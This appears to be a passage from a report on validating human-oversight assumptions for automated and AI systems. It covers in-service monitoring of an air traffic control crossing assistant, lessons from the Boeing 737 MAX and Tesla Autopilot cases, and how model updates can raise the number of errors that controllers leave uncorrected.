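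Controllers may reasonably object to cameras at their workstations. EASA points out that official investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, but a manager could use the same images to discipline someone. Controllers who expect that will report fewer workarounds. Before recording starts, the tower should agree with controllers on who may see the recordings and for what purpose.

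EXP-09 requires only the means to record, so a supplier could meet it even if nobody looked at the data. Under a companion objective, SA-03, the applicant should also define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to ensure that design assumptions hold. EASA leaves the figures to the applicant, and its example assumptions concern the operating conditions, not people.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask how an organisation detects degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Only misuse in that list is clearly about people. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a South African review of standards and research, concludes more generally that practical guidance for the operational phase is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. An authority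 that wants the supplier to monitor interventions will probably have to ask explicitly.

### How many airports it takes to notice a problem

Suppose the authority approved the assistant on the assumption that controllers would leave 3% of wrong permissions uncorrected, but in service they leave 20%. An airport with 200 crossings a day and one wrong permission in 10,000 would have about seven wrong permissions a year, and controllers would leave one or two uncorrected. The chance that they would correct every one in the first year is nearly one in four, and in that case the tower's safety manager would have no reason to worry.

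Ten such airports together have about 18 wrong permissions per quarter. The supplier could set the threshold for an investigation at three uncorrected mistakes per quarter across all ten. If 3% of wrong permissions go uncorrected, this threshold triggers a needless investigation in about 2% of quarters. If 20% go uncorrected, it triggers a justified one in about 70% of quarters. No single tower would notice the problem quickly, so the contract with each airport should require the airport to share its records with the supplier.

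Crossing the threshold also needs to have a consequence. For example, the supplier might have to report it to the authority within a week and stop the assistant from sending permissions until controllers have approved them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In both 737 MAX crashes, MCAS, which is conventional automation, not AI, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time and activated when that sensor indicated that the main wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

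Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong activation and follow a known procedure. It had also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on their controls, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance.

"Immediately" is not a measurable limit. The US House transportation committee, in its September 2020 final report, put the assumed response time at four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

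Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the force on the control column. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that such a failure produces. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

The crews of the accident flights had a much more confusing problem. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS then pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the electric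 trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the control columns. The flight data suggest they turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS activated again.

A better test would have simulated the failure of the sensor itself, with all the resulting alerts, and used ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was coming. Boeing could then have timed how long they took to reach the cut-off switches and compared this with how long they had to recover the aircraft.

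On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew faced the same fault. They countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The flight recorder therefore held evidence that a trained crew had not responded as Boeing assumed. Routine analysis of that data would probably not have been fast enough to stop the next flight, but the Ethiopian crash came more than four months later.

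The FAA made the same assumption in its first response, an emergency directive issued in November 2018. The directive described the symptoms and told pilots to use the existing procedure and leave the switches off, but pilots still had to recognise the fault among the same alerts.

### What changed after the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

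- Require Boeing to consider the effect of all possible alerts wherever its 737 MAX assessments assumed an immediate and correct response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Require the same for other US transport aeroplanes.
- Notify foreign regulators.
- Develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses.
- Write these methods into the regulations and guidance.
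- Develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most.
- Require aircraft to have such systems.

The FAA's November 2020 directive for the 737 MAX required new software that compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The FAA also required simulator training. The software change is a stronger remedy than training alone because it reduces how often the aircraft needs the pilot's quick response.

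Congress changed the wider certification process in December 2020. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reproduces a section of the law that requires an expert review of assumptions about pilots, including how long they need to respond when a failure triggers several conflicting alerts. Another section, described in the FAA's *N 8110.120*, requires applicants to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to check at several milestones whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. MCAS had changed in this way when Boeing extended it to lower speeds during development. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the same hazard classification.

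The FAA finalised new rules and guidance on system safety assessments in August 2024. The fourth recommendation, on methods, is harder to satisfy. In 2023, GAMA found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about pilots in hazard assessments and recommended that the industry create a method. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* has since published guides to predicting crew errors and, in December 2025, to choosing representative pilots.

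Replacing four seconds with a larger universal number would repeat the mistake. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), found that the more specific a result is, the less it applies elsewhere, as with the number of seconds a pilot takes to respond in a given situation. The review also recommended exploring whether the FAA could compile anonymised data on pilots' performance after approval, which FAA staff interviewed for the review also wanted.

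### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. The car checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, so its safety depended on the assumption that a driver who moved the wheel now and then was also watching the road and ready to act.

The US road safety regulator NHTSA (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes in detail. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable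 crashes.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. UN rules on driver assistance also require escalating warnings and a lockout.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy in April 2024 because updated cars had also crashed and its own tests had raised concerns. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Opening the inquiry did not show that the remedy had failed. Anyone who wants to cite the recall as a solution would first need to check whether NHTSA has closed the inquiry and what it found.

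To test the assumption before sale, Tesla could have lent cars to ordinary drivers for several months and recorded where they looked. It could then have put those drivers on a test track, with the car approaching a stationary obstacle that Autopilot would not handle, and measured how many braked in time. Tesla would have learned little from a first drive with an engineer in the passenger seat, since few people stop paying attention on their first day.

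Once the cars were in service, a pattern of crashes in which drivers braked late or not at all pointed to failures of supervision. Earlier signs could have been long periods with the minimum force on the wheel, frequent attention warnings, and use on roads for which Tesla had not designed the feature. NHTSA also found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, but airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A company that counts only those crashes will underestimate how often supervision fails.

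### What an update does to the evidence

Suppliers normally test an updated model for accuracy. But even a more accurate version can make the evidence about operators obsolete if it makes mistakes at times when operators have learned to expect few.

A security patch needs no new operator test if it leaves every output, explanation and response time unchanged on a large set of recorded traffic, because it should not affect the controller. An update can still need a test when only the outputs stay the same. For example, a new explanation can make operators accept more wrong outputs.

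The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Compliance includes Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so an unplanned retraining that left them unable to do so could qualify. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined and documented in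 advance do not count as substantial.

Both approaches reward planning, which is sensible because operators would have to work with known faults for longer if every correction had to wait for a full review. But a plan that requires testing only the model's accuracy could allow an update that makes the operator and the system perform worse together. The authority should therefore check that the plan includes an operator criterion and specifies when to apply it.

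### Deciding whether to retest the operators

A supplier could take these steps before each update:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases, and list the mistakes that disappeared, stayed or appeared.
2. Check whether the display, explanations, timing or division of tasks has changed. If so, train operators on the change and test them with it.
3. If the mistakes have changed, estimate how many will go uncorrected, using what is known about how often operators catch each kind.
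4. If that number could rise, or if nobody knows how well operators catch a new kind of mistake, test operators on those mistakes before releasing the update. Use a realistic trial if a late response could cause serious harm.
5. Record the result with the software version, and review the interventions more often in the first months.

Suppose the supplier retrains the crossing assistant to make fewer mistakes at dusk. The table shows invented results for ten million permissions, assuming that controllers catch 99% of mistakes at dusk, when they expect them, and 79% at midday, when they don't.

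| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permissions at dusk | 900 | 200 |
| Wrong permissions at midday | 100 | 400 |
| All wrong permissions | 1,000 | 600 |
| Caught by controllers | 970 (97%) | 514 (86%) |
| Uncorrected | 30 | 86 |

The new version makes 40% fewer mistakes, but nearly three times as many go uncorrected. The controllers are as good at catching mistakes as before at each time of day. They catch a smaller share overall because most of the remaining mistakes now come at midday, when controllers are less likely to catch them.

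Controllers would have to catch at least 93% of the midday mistakes to leave no more than 30 mistakes uncorrected. The supplier could show them examples, train them to check more carefully at midday and then test them. Demonstrating a catch rate of at least 93% with 95% confidence would take 42 independent trials without a miss, and more if each controller did several.

The tower should keep the old version, at least at midday, until the controllers pass. Using the new version only at dusk would leave about 23 mistakes uncorrected, fewer than with either version alone. But the supplier would first have to show that switching between the two is safe.
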